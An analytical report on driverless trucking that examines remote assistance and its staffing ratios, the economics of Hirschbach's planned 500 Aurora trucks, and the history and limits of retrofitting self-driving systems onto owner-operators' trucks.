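Much of the public detail about remote work comes from letters that seven developers sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Six of them run or develop driverless cars and shuttles. Aurora was the only trucking company, and Interiano (2026) answered on its behalf in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

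If a crash has closed two lanes of an interstate and a police officer is waving traffic onto the shoulder, a driverless truck's software may detect the cones and stopped vehicles but fail to identify the route it should take. The truck then slows or stops and sends a request for help. At Waymo, the robotaxi company, the system assigns each request to an available worker with the right training, who may help a car in Phoenix and then one in Los Angeles.

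The remote assistant sees the camera images and, in some systems, the path the software proposes. The assistant might confirm that the shoulder is open, approve the path or draw another one. The software then checks the advice against what its sensors currently detect. If a firefighter has stepped in front of the truck, the truck should wait regardless of the advice. After the truck moves off, the assistant waits for the next request.

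If no remote worker replies, an Aurora truck is supposed to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the highway. Problems that remote workers can't solve go to someone who can reach the truck.

Waymo's software resolves most of its requests for help before a person answers, according to the company's letter, which Markey's office published alongside Interiano's. An assistant's input usually takes seconds. Waymo's assistants respond to requests rather than monitoring particular cars for problems. This avoids some of the trouble that Bainbridge described, since people are poor at watching for rare events but quite good at answering questions. The assistants still have to understand a scene they have only just begun to look at.

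*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report that Senator Edward J. Markey's office produced from these letters, casts doubt on the companies' assurances. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. They also said that their software would reject dangerous advice, but federal crash investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave it wrong information. Software may be better at checking whether a path is clear than whether it is legal to take. The incident shows that an assistant's mistake can lead to illegal driving, though one incident among millions of trips does not show that remote assistance is generally unsafe.

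### Remote driving

At 65 miles an hour, a truck travels about 29 feet in 300 milliseconds, a video-link delay that Markey's office describes as potentially dangerous for remote driving. Waymo's typical one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those in the Philippines. Either delay would be a serious handicap for someone steering at speed, but matters much less for someone approving a route while the software handles the brakes.

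The two kinds of work also need very different numbers of people. A remote driver can drive only one truck at a time. Early developers expected to use a lot of remote driving. Starsky Robotics planned in 2018 to have people steer its trucks remotely between distribution centres and the highway, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Self-Driving Trucks Will Always Need People*. Einride, a Swedish company, needed a remote driver in about 10% of its early tests.

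Developers now use remote driving sparingly, if at all. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can steer them remotely. Tesla lets remote staff drive its robotaxis at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training when it wrote to Markey.

Kodiak has gone further than Aurora by working with Vay, a remote-driving company. In Transport Topics' *Kodiak Robotics Teams Up With Remote Driving Specialist Vay*, a Kodiak employee said a remote driver could help when a police officer is giving hand signals or the truck meets roadworks. The drivers hold commercial licences and see a nearly complete live view around the truck, according to FreightWaves' *Vay and Kodiak partner to integrate assisted autonomy technology*. A trucker's skills are directly useful in this job, but Kodiak is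 unlikely to need many remote drivers if it uses them only in unusual situations like these.

### Who can get a remote job

Aurora requires its remote assistants to have an ordinary US driving licence, at least five years' driving history and a clean record, but not a commercial licence. They work in Coppell, near Dallas, or in Pittsburgh, in 12-hour day or night shifts, three days one week and four the next. Interiano writes that Aurora has retrained some of its former safety drivers for the job, so drivers can move from the cab to the control room. But Aurora can also hire almost anyone who drives a car and passes its checks and training.

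That is likely to hold down pay. Interiano mentions bonuses, shares and benefits but no wages, and reliable pay figures for remote truck assistants are hard to find. Truckers start with a better understanding of the road and the freight, but a company that does not require a truck licence has little reason to pay extra for one.

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines, where they need a local licence but not an American one. Waymo keeps its most complex work, such as responding to collisions, in the United States. All the other companies that answered Markey keep their assistants in the country, and Aurora emphasizes that it does. Waymo has shown that much of the work can move abroad, and Markey's office found no federal standards for it. American truckers' jobs could therefore in principle move overseas, rather than to another city in the same country, as Pilbara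 drivers' jobs could move to Perth.

Tighter rules could make these jobs more suitable for truckers. Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, argues that even a small input can make a remote worker a driver. He writes in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a case could be made that a Waymo car drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it gets help. If regulators took this view of trucks, remote assistants might need commercial licences and have to follow the hours-of-service rules. Developers counter that the software steers and brakes throughout and can refuse the advice. Their argument fits the usual engineering definitions better, but it is weaker when the software follows advice it should have rejected.

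### How many trucks can one person supervise?

Developers rarely publish how many trucks each person supervises. In 2019, Einride's goal was ten vehicles per remote operator. Neither Aurora's letter nor Kodiak's remark about remote monitors gives a number. Transport Topics reports that each assistant would look after a group of trucks, and that the group could grow as fleets grow.

Robotaxis offer better evidence. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time in February 2026 for about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo (2026), or one for every 43 cars. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 294 people working 40-hour weeks, so Waymo has roughly one remote assistant on its staff for every ten cars. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis, partly out of concern for taxi drivers' jobs, according to a commentary that Human Progress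 quotes. They have since relaxed the rule.

A driverless truck would probably need less remote help than a robotaxi, because interstates produce fewer odd situations per mile than city streets and some of Waymo's requests for help concern things like a dirty seat. But a truck stopped on an interstate is more dangerous than a taxi stopped on a side street, so a trucking company may want people to answer faster.

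The ratio also changes as the software improves. A single update cut the need for remote assistance on Kodiak's trucks by 53%, according to MarketBeat. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. Waymo expects its staffing to grow more slowly than its mileage. Recordings of remote sessions help engineers reduce the need for future assistance.

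### Staffing a fleet of 200 trucks

A carrier with 200 driverless trucks, each running 200,000 miles a year, would cover 40 million miles. At 100,000 miles per driver, that is the work of 400 drivers.

If one remote worker can look after 20 trucks, the carrier needs 10 seats in its control room. A week has 168 hours, so covering each seat around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, or 42 people for all ten seats. Aurora's assistants actually average 42 hours a week, so four of them can cover a seat. The control room would therefore employ about one person for every ten driving jobs that the trucks replace.

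The calculation fits in one line:

remote jobs per driving job = 4.2 ÷ (trucks per seat × drivers' work per truck)

Each truck in the example does the work of two drivers, so the ratio of remote jobs to driving jobs is 4.2 ÷ (20 × 2), or 0.105. For the ratio to reach one, the carrier would have to assign just 2.1 trucks to each seat.

| Trucks per seat | Seats | Remote workers | Remote jobs per 100 driving jobs |
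|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 420 | 105 |
| 5 | 40 | 168 | 42 |
| 10 (Einride's 2019 goal) | 20 | 84 | 21 |
| 20 | 10 | 42 | 10.5 |
| 43 (Waymo's cars in 2026) | 5 | 21 | 5 |

No carrier would choose to run only two trucks per control-room seat unless the law required it, because that would save almost nothing on labour. Even China's old rule of three vehicles per operator would leave fewer remote jobs than driving jobs.

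Some changes to the assumptions would raise the number of remote workers needed. The example gives its 42 remote workers no holidays, while its figure of 100,000 miles a year already allows for a driver's time off. If each remote worker put in 1,800 hours a year instead of 2,080, the carrier would need 49. May Mobility, a shuttle company that also answered Markey, gives its remote workers about 80 minutes of breaks in a working day of a little over eight hours. Covering those breaks too would raise the total to about 58.

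The carrier might also need spare seats, because many requests can arrive at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and left Waymo cars stuck at junctions. Waymo told state regulators that emergency crews had to move two of them by hand. An ice storm on Interstate 45 could affect trucks similarly. Doubling the seats to prepare for such days would bring the staff to about 116, nearly three times the original figure but still only 29 remote jobs for every 100 driving jobs.

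Other changes would reduce the work. At 55 miles an hour, a truck needs about 3,640 hours to cover 200,000 miles, so it is moving for 42% of the year. On average, 83 of the 200 trucks would be on the road at once. If a remote worker could handle 20 moving trucks and parked ones needed no attention, five seats and 21 people would be enough. A software update as effective as Kodiak's would also cut the ten seats in the original example to five.

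Waymo's mileage can help check these results without guessing a ratio. Its cars drive about 4 million miles a week with 70 assistants on duty, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant works. A truck fleet that needed help at the same rate per mile would require 13 to 14 seats, or about 57 people, which is one for every seven drivers. That estimate is probably too high, since highway miles should be easier.

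Driverless trucking will tend to produce more remote jobs per truck in its early years than later, so present fleets can make the job prospects look better than they are. A company with 20 trucks might staff two seats day and night, one of them in a second city in case the first control room loses its connection. This would take eight or nine remote assistants, almost one for every two trucks, but the company could then add another 20 trucks without hiring anyone.

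Mission managers and dispatchers work alongside the remote assistants in the control room, though ordinary trucks need dispatchers too. Workers at hubs and fuel stops take on some of the driver's other tasks. If the carrier hired one more office worker for each of the original 42 assistants, its control room would employ 84 people, about a fifth of the 400.

Growth could in theory make up the difference. At 20 trucks per seat, the carrier would employ 400 remote assistants once it had about 1,900 trucks. But those trucks would do the work of 3,800 drivers, and unless freight grew to match, most of that work would be taken from drivers at this carrier or its competitors.

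## What driverless trucks cost a large fleet: Hirschbach's plan for 500

Carriers will replace many drivers only if driverless trucks save money or bring in more business. Hirschbach Motor Lines, a refrigerated carrier based in Dubuque, Iowa, offers a way to test this. It took some of Aurora's first driverless loads, and at the end of April 2026, Aurora announced a plan for Hirschbach to own 500 trucks with Aurora's self-driving system. Hirschbach has more than 3,000 trucks, including those of a carrier it recently bought.

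### What Hirschbach has agreed to

The plan is a memorandum of understanding, which does not oblige Hirschbach to buy anything. Deliveries would begin in 2027. The 500 trucks would eventually cover 500 million driverless miles, mostly on busy routes between customers' facilities in the southern United States. Aurora expects to receive hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal over several years.

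The memorandum left the final price and timing to a binding contract, which Aurora expected to sign by the end of 2026. The companies were still negotiating in late July. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said on the company's second-quarter earnings call that Hirschbach expected to add the trucks during 2027 and 2028, and that its contract would serve as the framework for other customers (*AUR Q2 2026 Earnings*, 2026). It is unclear whether they have signed since then. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) describes the plan as an agreement to purchase 500 vehicles, which makes it sound firmer than it is.

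The mileage works out to one million miles per truck. Aurora designed its current sensors and computers to last that many miles, so Hirschbach seems to plan to use the equipment for its full design life. At 200,000 miles a year, this would take five years.

### Who owns the truck and who answers for it

Aurora's customers currently buy Transportation as a Service, in which Aurora owns and insures the truck, runs it under its own federal carrier registration and charges for moving the freight. Hirschbach would use Driver as a Service for its 500 trucks, in which the carrier buys the truck and pays Aurora a fee for the automated driving. Aurora says the subscription includes the self-driving hardware and software, map updates and a control system that monitors the truck and connects to the carrier's dispatch software.

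| | Transportation as a Service | Driver as a Service |
|---|---|---|
| Owns and runs the truck | Aurora | Carrier |
| Maintains it | Aurora | Carrier, with Aurora supporting the self-driving system |
| Insures it | Aurora | Carrier, with Aurora covering the self-driving system |
| Target price per mile | Above $2 | Above $0.85 |

The insurance terms for Driver as a Service are not yet settled. David Maday, Aurora's finance chief, told investors that the company wanted to cover only the self-driving system and "not other things that happen". That boundary could be hard to draw. If a tyre bursts and the software then steers badly, Aurora and Hirschbach would each have a reason to blame the other. Hirschbach would also answer to federal inspectors for the truck's condition, as it does for its ordinary trucks, and a court could hold either company liable for a crash.

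The price targets come from CFi.CN's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese report on Aurora's second-quarter results. Yahoo Finance's *Aurora Innovation Touts 250K Incident-Free Driverless Miles, Targets 200+ Trucks in 2026* also reports that Maday is aiming for about $0.85 a mile, compared with roughly $1.00 for a human driver. Aurora's price range has risen since 2025, when it was 65 to 85 cents according to *Aurora Innovation at Canaccord Genuity Conference*, and the minimum is now 85 cents.

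Two totals that Aurora has published fit these targets. At $0.85 a mile, Hirschbach's 500 million miles would bring Aurora $425 million. That matches its published total of "hundreds of millions", but so would the revenue at $0.65 a mile. Aurora also expects just over 200 Transportation as a Service trucks to earn about $80 million a year. That is about $400,000 per truck, or about 200,000 miles at $2 a mile.

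Aurora would keep a larger share of its revenue under Driver as a Service, because the carrier would pay for the truck and the fuel. Aurora plans to move customers to the service one at a time during 2027, and Maday said the company could support up to 500 trucks of its own in the meantime.

### The cost of a mile with and without a driver

The cost of running any truck can be split into three parts:

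cost per mile = yearly fixed cost ÷ miles a year + running cost per mile + driver's pay or automation fee per mile

Fixed costs, such as payments on the truck, don't change with distance, so the fixed cost per mile falls the farther the truck travels. Running costs, such as fuel, rise with every mile.

The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026) found that an ordinary truck cost an average of $2.336 a mile to run in 2025, the most its annual survey has recorded. Without fuel the cost was $1.854, so fuel added about 48 cents. Drivers' wages came to 81.8 cents and their benefits to 21 cents, according to Truckers News' *Trucking's operational costs reached new high of $2.336 per mile in 2025* (2026). Wages and benefits together came to $1.028 a mile, which supports Maday's figure for a human driver.

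Among the other costs, Transport Topics' *Truck operating costs rose 3.4% in 2025, ATRI finds* lists 5 cents for tyres, 4.3 cents for tolls and 40.4 cents for repair and maintenance. The 40.4 cents is almost certainly for payments on trucks and trailers instead, which ATRI put at 39 cents in 2024. The article also gives 39 cents for repairs in 2024, but a rise from 39 to 40.4 cents is 3.6%, not the 8.6% it reports. Repairs cost about 20 cents in 2024, so they probably cost about 21.5 cents in 2025. That leaves roughly 11 cents, mostly for insurance.

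If the average truck covers 100,000 miles a year, its payments, insurance and permits come to about $51,800 a year. The table compares this truck with an automated one on the terms Aurora is aiming for, first at the same mileage and then at twice that.

| Cost per mile | Ordinary truck, 100,000 miles a year | Automated, 100,000 miles | Automated, 200,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed costs | $0.518 | $0.518 | $0.259 |
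| Running costs | $0.790 | $0.790 | $0.790 |
| Driver or automation fee | $1.028 | $0.850 | $0.850 |
| Total | $2.336 | $2.158 | $1.899 |

The automated truck saves about 44 cents a mile, or 19%, which would be worth about $87,000 a year per truck. Cheaper driving accounts for 18 cents of that. The other 26 cents, about 60% of the saving, depend on keeping the truck busy so that it covers more miles each year.

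Urmson gives a similar account of why carriers are interested. When an analyst asked whether customers mainly wanted more capacity, better use of their trucks or lower driver costs, he said it was "much more the first two". The arithmetic supports his answer, although he had an obvious reason to play down the saving on drivers.

The comparison is rough, because ATRI's averages cover many kinds of carrier and Hirschbach's refrigerated trailers cost more to run than plain ones. Driver costs could rise faster than they have recently. ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) attributes their moderate growth partly to a soft labour market. If driver pay rose by 10 cents a mile, the saving would grow by the same amount, unless Aurora raised its fee to match.

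### Can a truck cover 200,000 miles a year?

Aurora's $80 million target for 200 trucks seems achievable, since the driverless trucks hauling freight for Werner were running at a rate of over 225,000 miles a year in spring 2026. At $2 a mile, a truck with that mileage would earn $450,000 a year, so Aurora could meet its target even if each truck drove about 11% fewer miles. That allowance is sensible because a small group of trucks on a few well-chosen routes is likely to be busier than a fleet of 200.

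But Aurora was earning less than $2 a mile in early 2026. It took in about $1 million in the first quarter, while its trucks were covering commercial miles at a rate of roughly 800,000 a quarter, which works out at about $1.25 a mile. Even if revenue was nearly $1.5 million and had been rounded down, the figure would be about $1.90. The $2 price was therefore still a target, though this does not show that carriers will refuse to pay it, because early customers may have had discounts and most of those miles had a safety driver on board.

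Analysts' forecasts collected by Visible Alpha (2026) put Aurora at 12,248 trucks and $2.4 billion in trucking revenue in 2030. Those totals imply about $196,000 per truck, so Visible Alpha's figure of roughly $3.5 million per truck must be a mistake. At 85 cents a mile, a truck would have to cover about 230,000 miles a year to earn $196,000. The analysts therefore seem to have accepted both Aurora's price and its mileage, and their forecast is not independent evidence for either.

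Teams of two drivers already reach such mileages. If utilisation alone saved 26 cents a mile, carriers would have a strong reason to run many more teams, but most don't. Teams are hard to recruit and usually cost more per mile. Many loads also don't need to arrive overnight, and many warehouses unload only at set times. An automated truck removes the recruitment problem but still has to wait for the warehouse to open.

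On a longer route, a truck can wait longer between trips and still cover 200,000 miles a year. On the Fort Worth–Phoenix route, it would make 200 one-way trips, or one every 44 hours. Driving takes about 18 of those hours, which leaves 26 for loading, repairs and delays. On the 240-mile route from Dallas to Houston, the carrier would need to find loads for 833 trips, and the truck would have only about six hours between them.

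Keeping a driverless truck loaded may be harder than finding the truck. Freight was so weak after 2022 that carriers cut their truck numbers by 2.4% and left 10% of their trucks without a driver, according to J. J. Keller's *Cuts were made but still costs rise* (2026). A driverless truck avoids the driver problem, but it can easily sit idle for lack of a load while the fleet continues to make payments on it.

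Phoenix is probably the best place for Hirschbach to start. Transport Topics' *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix* (2026) reports that the route supports Hirschbach's expedited service, where customers pay for speed. Carriers often use two-driver teams for such freight. Compared with a team, an automated truck adds little utilisation but saves the cost of two drivers who are difficult to replace.

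### What the simple sum leaves out

One omission is the labour at each end of the trip. With transfer hubs, each load takes about four hours of local driving and two hours of yard work. At about $35 an hour ($28 in wages, plus benefits), this adds about $210 per load. On a 1,000-mile trip that is 21 cents a mile, roughly half the saving.

Most loads are shorter. By the end of April 2026, Aurora had driven more than 800,000 miles for Hirschbach on just over 2,000 loads, an average of about 400 miles each. Hub labour would add about 53 cents a mile to such a load, more than the saving of 44 cents. A load would have to travel about 480 miles for the saving to cover hub labour. The real break-even distance is probably longer, because this estimate leaves out the yards and local tractors, which are likely to cost more than the carrier saves in automation fees on local miles.

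With endpoint operation, a 400-mile load needs only two hours of work around the truck. That adds at most $70, or 17.5 cents a mile, and reduces the saving to about 26 cents a mile. This explains why Hirschbach's plan concentrates on routes between customers' facilities.

The formula also assumes that annual payments on a truck stay the same even if it covers twice as many miles, but trucks lose value with mileage as well as age. Many large carriers sell a tractor at around 500,000 miles, which one of these trucks would reach in two and a half years. If Hirschbach had to replace its trucks at the usual mileage, payments would stay at about 40 cents a mile instead of halving, and the total saving would fall from 44 cents a mile to about 24. The actual saving is probably between those two figures, because trailers wear more slowly and a carrier that wears out a truck sooner pays less interest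 on it. Hirschbach could also run each truck for the full million miles, but its repair bills would be higher and the truck would have little resale value.

| Assumptions for the automated truck | Cost per mile | Saving per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, 200,000 miles a year | $1.899 | $0.437 |
| Truck wears out by mileage | $2.101 | $0.235 |
| Transfer hubs, 1,000-mile loads | $2.109 | $0.227 |
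| Transfer hubs, 400-mile loads | $2.424 | –$0.088 |
| Endpoint operation, 400-mile loads | $2.074 | $0.262 |
| Endpoint operation, 400-mile loads, truck wears out by mileage | $2.276 | $0.060 |

Of the assumptions here, only the use of transfer hubs on loads of ordinary length would turn the saving into a loss on its own. If Hirschbach uses endpoint operation, it would save between 6 and 26 cents a mile, or roughly 3% to 11% of the cost of an ordinary truck. The lower figure would hardly justify the risk, because an automation fee of 91 cents a mile would cancel the saving, and Aurora's target is "above" 85 cents.

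Empty trips could also use up the saving. A human driver who delivers in Phoenix can go to Tucson or Los Angeles for the next load, while a driverless truck can only go where Aurora has cleared it to drive. If an ordinary truck runs empty for 15% of its miles, it costs $2.75 per loaded mile. In the simple sum, an automated truck could run empty for up to 31% of its miles before it cost more than that, but the limit is lower once labour and wear are included. Trucks on busy routes with freight in both directions should stay well below the limit, though Hirschbach may have trouble finding enough of these routes for 500 trucks.

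Insurance probably matters less. If premiums rose in line with mileage, they would add about 6 cents a mile to the simple sum. Maday told investors that Aurora gets "really good rates" because of its safety performance, but admitted its record is still limited. One serious crash could raise premiums for the whole fleet, because every truck runs the same software.

Fuel is the main item that could improve the result. Aurora (2026) told a California commission that its system could reduce fuel use by up to 32%. That would save about 15 cents a mile, nearly as much as the saving on the driver. But 32% is a maximum, and driving more slowly, one of the surest ways to save fuel, also reduces the miles a truck can cover. A 10% reduction is more plausible and would save about 5 cents a mile.

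### Who would keep the saving?

Freight rates could fall as driverless trucks spread, because carriers with lower costs can charge less. At 26 cents a mile over 100 million automated miles a year, Hirschbach would save about $26 million. Its other 2,500 or so trucks might cover 250 million miles a year. If its revenue per mile roughly equals its cost per mile, a drop of just over 3% in rates across the whole fleet would cancel the savings.

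Hirschbach might still be right to buy the trucks. If enough competitors automate, rates will fall for every carrier, and one that kept all its drivers would face the lower rates without cutting its costs. Urmson told investors that carriers not using Aurora's system within five years "just won't be competitive in long haul". He is selling the system, and five years looks optimistic given Aurora's delays, but the competitive pressure is real. It would be greatest for carriers and owner-operators running ordinary trucks on the same routes.

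Aurora could also take more of the saving by raising its fee. By the simple calculation, an automated truck remains cheaper than an ordinary one until the fee reaches about $1.29 a mile. A carrier that has let its long-haul drivers go would struggle to refuse an increase. Competition from Kodiak and others should limit increases, though a truck built around one developer's sensors cannot easily switch to another's.

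Aurora needs the revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $3 million in revenue but spent $8 million to provide the service and $203 million on research and development, according to Quartr's *Aurora Innovation* (2026). Aurora expects its current hardware to cost less than half as much as the previous version, which should bring it closer to covering its direct costs, but larger profits depend on a third version.

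Detailed outside estimates that contradict Aurora's prices are hard to find. In *Measuring What Matters*, the consultancy BCG offers a framework for comparing the cost per mile of different systems and points out that successful adoption depends on much more than the driving technology. Paxton bases his doubts on the industry's record. He writes that self-driving trucks have seemed about to take off for a very long time, and that by the early 2020s the field was full of failed startups. He now sees "signs of life", a fair description of a business with customers but very little revenue.

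### Where 500 trucks would come from

Hirschbach can get automated trucks in two ways. In an upfit, one company builds an ordinary new tractor and another adds the self-driving system before the truck enters service. Roush does this with International tractors at a plant dedicated to Aurora. Or the truck maker can install the system on its own assembly line, as Volvo has begun to do in Virginia. Factory installation should eventually be cheaper, but it takes years to prepare, so upfitting will supply most of Aurora's trucks at first.

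Roush could build Hirschbach's 500 trucks in 25 weeks at its full rate of 20 a week. Volvo plans to start driverless operations with its own trucks in the first quarter of 2027 and expects to have more than 300 by the end of that year, though these are for its own freight business. The parts supplier Aumovio is due to start making Aurora's third-generation hardware in the second half of 2027, at a Texas factory meant to equip tens of thousands of trucks. Paccar plans to use this hardware in trucks from its own assembly lines.

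Aurora's schedule has already slipped, though the planned supply would be ample for deliveries over two years. In July Aurora expected Roush to reach 20 trucks a week in October, but by its third-quarter results it had moved this to early December. It had also postponed its target of 200 driverless trucks from the end of 2026 to the end of February 2027, and cut its 2026 revenue forecast from $14–16 million to about $9 million. Revenue in the first nine months was $6 million, so the new forecast implies about $3 million for the last quarter, or $12 million a year. Aurora would need to increase that almost sevenfold to reach the $80 million rate.

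A two-month delay would do little harm to Hirschbach's plan. But if the trucks arrive later than that, Hirschbach may do better to wait for the third-generation hardware, which Aurora expects to be considerably cheaper to make. A carrier that buys 500 trucks in 2027 could be competing in 2029 with one that paid less for better trucks.

### What the plan would mean for Hirschbach's drivers

At 200,000 miles each, the 500 trucks would cover 100 million miles a year, about as many as 1,000 ordinary long-haul drivers. They would equal about a sixth of the carrier's present fleet but could drive as many miles as a third of it.

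Hirschbach describes the result as a hybrid network, with automated trucks on long-haul routes and drivers on shorter routes that get them home every day. Its experienced drivers helped evaluate Aurora's system before the Texas launch. To add all 500 trucks and keep every driver, the carrier would have to find enough new freight to increase its total mileage by about a third in two years. If its freight did not grow, it would need about 1,000 fewer long-haul drivers. It could probably make that reduction without layoffs, since about 1,300 of its 3,000 drivers leave in a normal year.

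The number of local driving jobs depends on whether Hirschbach uses hubs. At 400 miles per load, 100 million miles is 250,000 loads a year. If each load takes four hours of local driving, Hirschbach would need about 480 full-time local drivers with hubs, and another 240 full-time workers in the yards. If the trucks drive themselves all the way between endpoints, it would need no local drivers on these routes and at most 240 people to work around the trucks.

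With hubs, local jobs would therefore replace nearly half of the lost driving jobs, but on loads of this length the hubs would cost Hirschbach more than they saved. If the driverless trucks go all the way to the customer instead, Hirschbach would have to find any shorter routes for its remaining drivers in other freight.

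## Fitting a self-driving system to an owner-operator's truck

Hirschbach can spread the risk of automation over hundreds of trucks, and it has staff to arrange yards, repairs and freight. An owner-operator typically has one truck and drives it. If a mechanic could add self-driving software to that truck, the owner might send it out alone and keep the earnings instead of losing work to a fleet. Startups have been proposing such retrofits since at least 2016.

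### Otto's kit and its successors

Anthony Levandowski and Lior Ron, both formerly of Google, founded Otto in January 2016. *15 Former Google Engineers Want to Turn Commercial Semis Into Self-Driving Trucks* (Zillman, 2016) reports that Otto's self-driving kit would cost $30,000 and fit trucks built after 2013. It would hold a steady speed in one lane and slow down or stop when necessary, but not change lanes. Otto planned to start with owner-operators, who would sleep while the truck drove and so avoid paying a second driver.

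IEEE Spectrum reported that Levandowski thought retrofitting would give Otto an advantage over companies that put their systems into new trucks. By July 2016 Otto had fitted three Volvo tractors, which could drive themselves only on interstates, where lane markings are clear. *Autonomous by Retrofit* (Lockwood, 2016) reported that Otto had no date for selling the kit. The technology was far from what the plan required, because a truck whose driver is asleep has to handle closed lanes and its own breakdowns, and Otto's trucks could not change lanes.

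Uber agreed to buy Otto that August for a reported $680 million (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Car Plans Involve a Trucking Startup*). A few months later, one of Otto's trucks carried a load of beer 120 miles through Colorado. But Uber closed the truck programme in July 2018, and an executive said the company would work "exclusively with cars" (*Uber hits brakes on self-driving trucks*, 2018). Five months earlier, Uber had settled a lawsuit in which Waymo accused it of using stolen trade secrets. The lawsuit may have contributed to the closure, though Uber did not give it as a reason. Cannon (2018), in *Uber's puzzling and brief ride through autonomous trucking*, regretted the decision because a retrofit seemed able to automate any truck already on the road. He also thought lidar would make such systems too expensive for all but the largest carriers.

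Starsky Robotics, founded in 2015, built a system without lidar. It fitted existing trucks with cameras, radar, ultrasonic sensors, and motors that worked the accelerator, brakes and steering, according to The Drive's *Starsky Robotics Unveils a Self-Driving Truck That Could Kill Uber Subsidiary Otto*. Starsky planned for remote drivers to handle the local roads at each end of a trip. In 2019 one of its trucks drove nine miles in Florida with nobody on board. Starsky used the equipment in its own business, a licensed carrier with about 50 trucks and 45 drivers (Overdrive's *Tech developers*, 2019).

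Starsky Robotics closed in March 2020, after a $20 million funding round fell through. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, mainly blamed timing. Freight had been weak for about 18 months, investors disliked a startup that ran its own trucks, and machine learning was improving more slowly than they had expected (Crowe, 2020, *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown*). He thought nobody should bet a business on AI making safe driving decisions. Aurora's driverless trucks have since shown that he was too pessimistic about the technology, but Starsky could not have survived the five years until they arrived.

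Levandowski had also lowered his ambitions. His next company, Pronto, offered a camera-based Level 2 system called Copilot for about $5,000, which technicians could fit in a day. He said computers had "hit the ceiling" in dealing with unusual situations (FreightWaves' *Tech pioneer Levandowski talks state of autonomous trucking at Transparency 2019*, 2019). Pronto later turned to quarries and mines, where it agreed to automate more than 100 trucks for the building-materials company Heidelberg Materials (FreightWaves' *From a road to perdition to an autonomous path of redemption*).

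The Californian developer Plus began selling a Level 2 retrofit called Plus Build in 2022. It took less than 12 hours to install, and Plus estimated that it cut fuel use by at least 10%, according to FreightWaves' *Plus upfits older trucks with semi-autonomous software*. The customers were large fleets, including Amazon's. The company, now called PlusAI, has since moved to factory-fitted systems. Its chief executive, David Liu, says retrofitting is the quickest way to build a prototype but "not a scalable model" (FreightWaves' *The real barrier to driverless trucks is no longer software*).

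In 2024 the startup Mars Auto said it could automate a truck for $7,000 using cameras, without lidar or detailed maps. That price would suit an owner-operator, but Mars Auto's chief executive said the company was concentrating on freight services, "not on selling systems" (Menzies, 2024, *Mars Auto looks to automate Class 8 trucks for $7K*). Like Starsky, it wanted to compete with owner-operators for freight.

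### What an owner can buy in 2026

An owner-operator who wants Level 2 in 2026 will usually have to buy a truck that already has it. Plus Build's features resembled those Daimler already offered as Detroit Assurance. In November 2026, CCJ, a trade magazine, test-drove the latest version of Detroit Assurance in the 2027 Freightliner Cascadia. An owner who can't afford a new truck can look for a used one with an earlier version.

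Level 2 retrofits for individual owners are hard to find. Simpler safety kits are available for existing trucks. One from Bitsensing warns the driver of hazards but does not drive the truck (Vision Systems Design's *Bitsensing Unveils ADAS Kit for Commercial Vehicles*).

No developer appears to sell a Level 4 system to people with one truck. Kodiak's agreement with DTL Transport is for 75 trucks (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking*, 2026), and Waabi's customer Warrior Logistics has more than 200 (Transport Topics' *Volvo News Updates*). The technology adds $125,000 to $150,000 to the roughly $200,000 price of a tractor, according to Axios' *The math is improving for autonomous trucks* (2026). The added amount is four to five times the price of Otto's kit, and the owner would also need a new truck.

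### Why Level 4 needs a different truck

In a Level 2 truck, the driver is the backup. If the power steering fails, the driver can still turn the wheel with some effort. If the electronics that control the brakes fail, the driver can press the pedal and slow the truck with air pressure. A driverless truck needs backup steering and braking systems that keep working when the main ones fail.

Heavy Duty Trucking's *Daimler's Redundant Chassis for Autonomous-Truck Operation* (2021) describes the backup systems in Daimler's chassis. Two electronic units control the brakes, and either can bring the truck to a safe stop. Two motors turn the steering, and each can take commands from the self-driving system. A second communications network links the most important parts, and the electrical supply is designed to keep them running through a fault. Waymo, which was then developing trucks with Daimler,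 drew up more than 1,500 new requirements for the vehicle. Volvo duplicates six systems in its autonomous truck, including the computers, and the truck also has backup lights, according to CCJ's *How Volvo became a trucking company, too*.

Paul Konasewich of Paccar told Truck News in *Autonomous truck adoption is expanding, though more slowly than first expected* that backups of this kind did not exist as recently as 2020. Most trucks now on the road therefore lack them. A mechanic could in principle replace the steering, brakes and wiring of an old truck, but someone would have to design and test the conversion for that model. A fleet buying 500 identical tractors can spread the cost of that work across them, but owner-operators' trucks vary in make and age, and some have worn parts.

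The sensors also have to suit the truck, because cabs differ in height and shape, which changes where the sensors can go and what they can see. If a camera points one degree to the left of the direction set in the software, an object 1,000 feet ahead will appear about 17 feet from its true position. A highway lane is 12 feet wide, so the truck could brake for a car in the next lane or fail to brake for one in its own.

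The software is becoming easier to move from one truck to another. In June 2026 Waabi said its system could drive Volvo's autonomous truck without retraining or new data (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Waabi, Volvo Claim Breakthrough in Scaling Autonomous Trucking*, 2026). But Volvo had built that truck for driverless use, so the result is of little help to the owner of a 2018 tractor.

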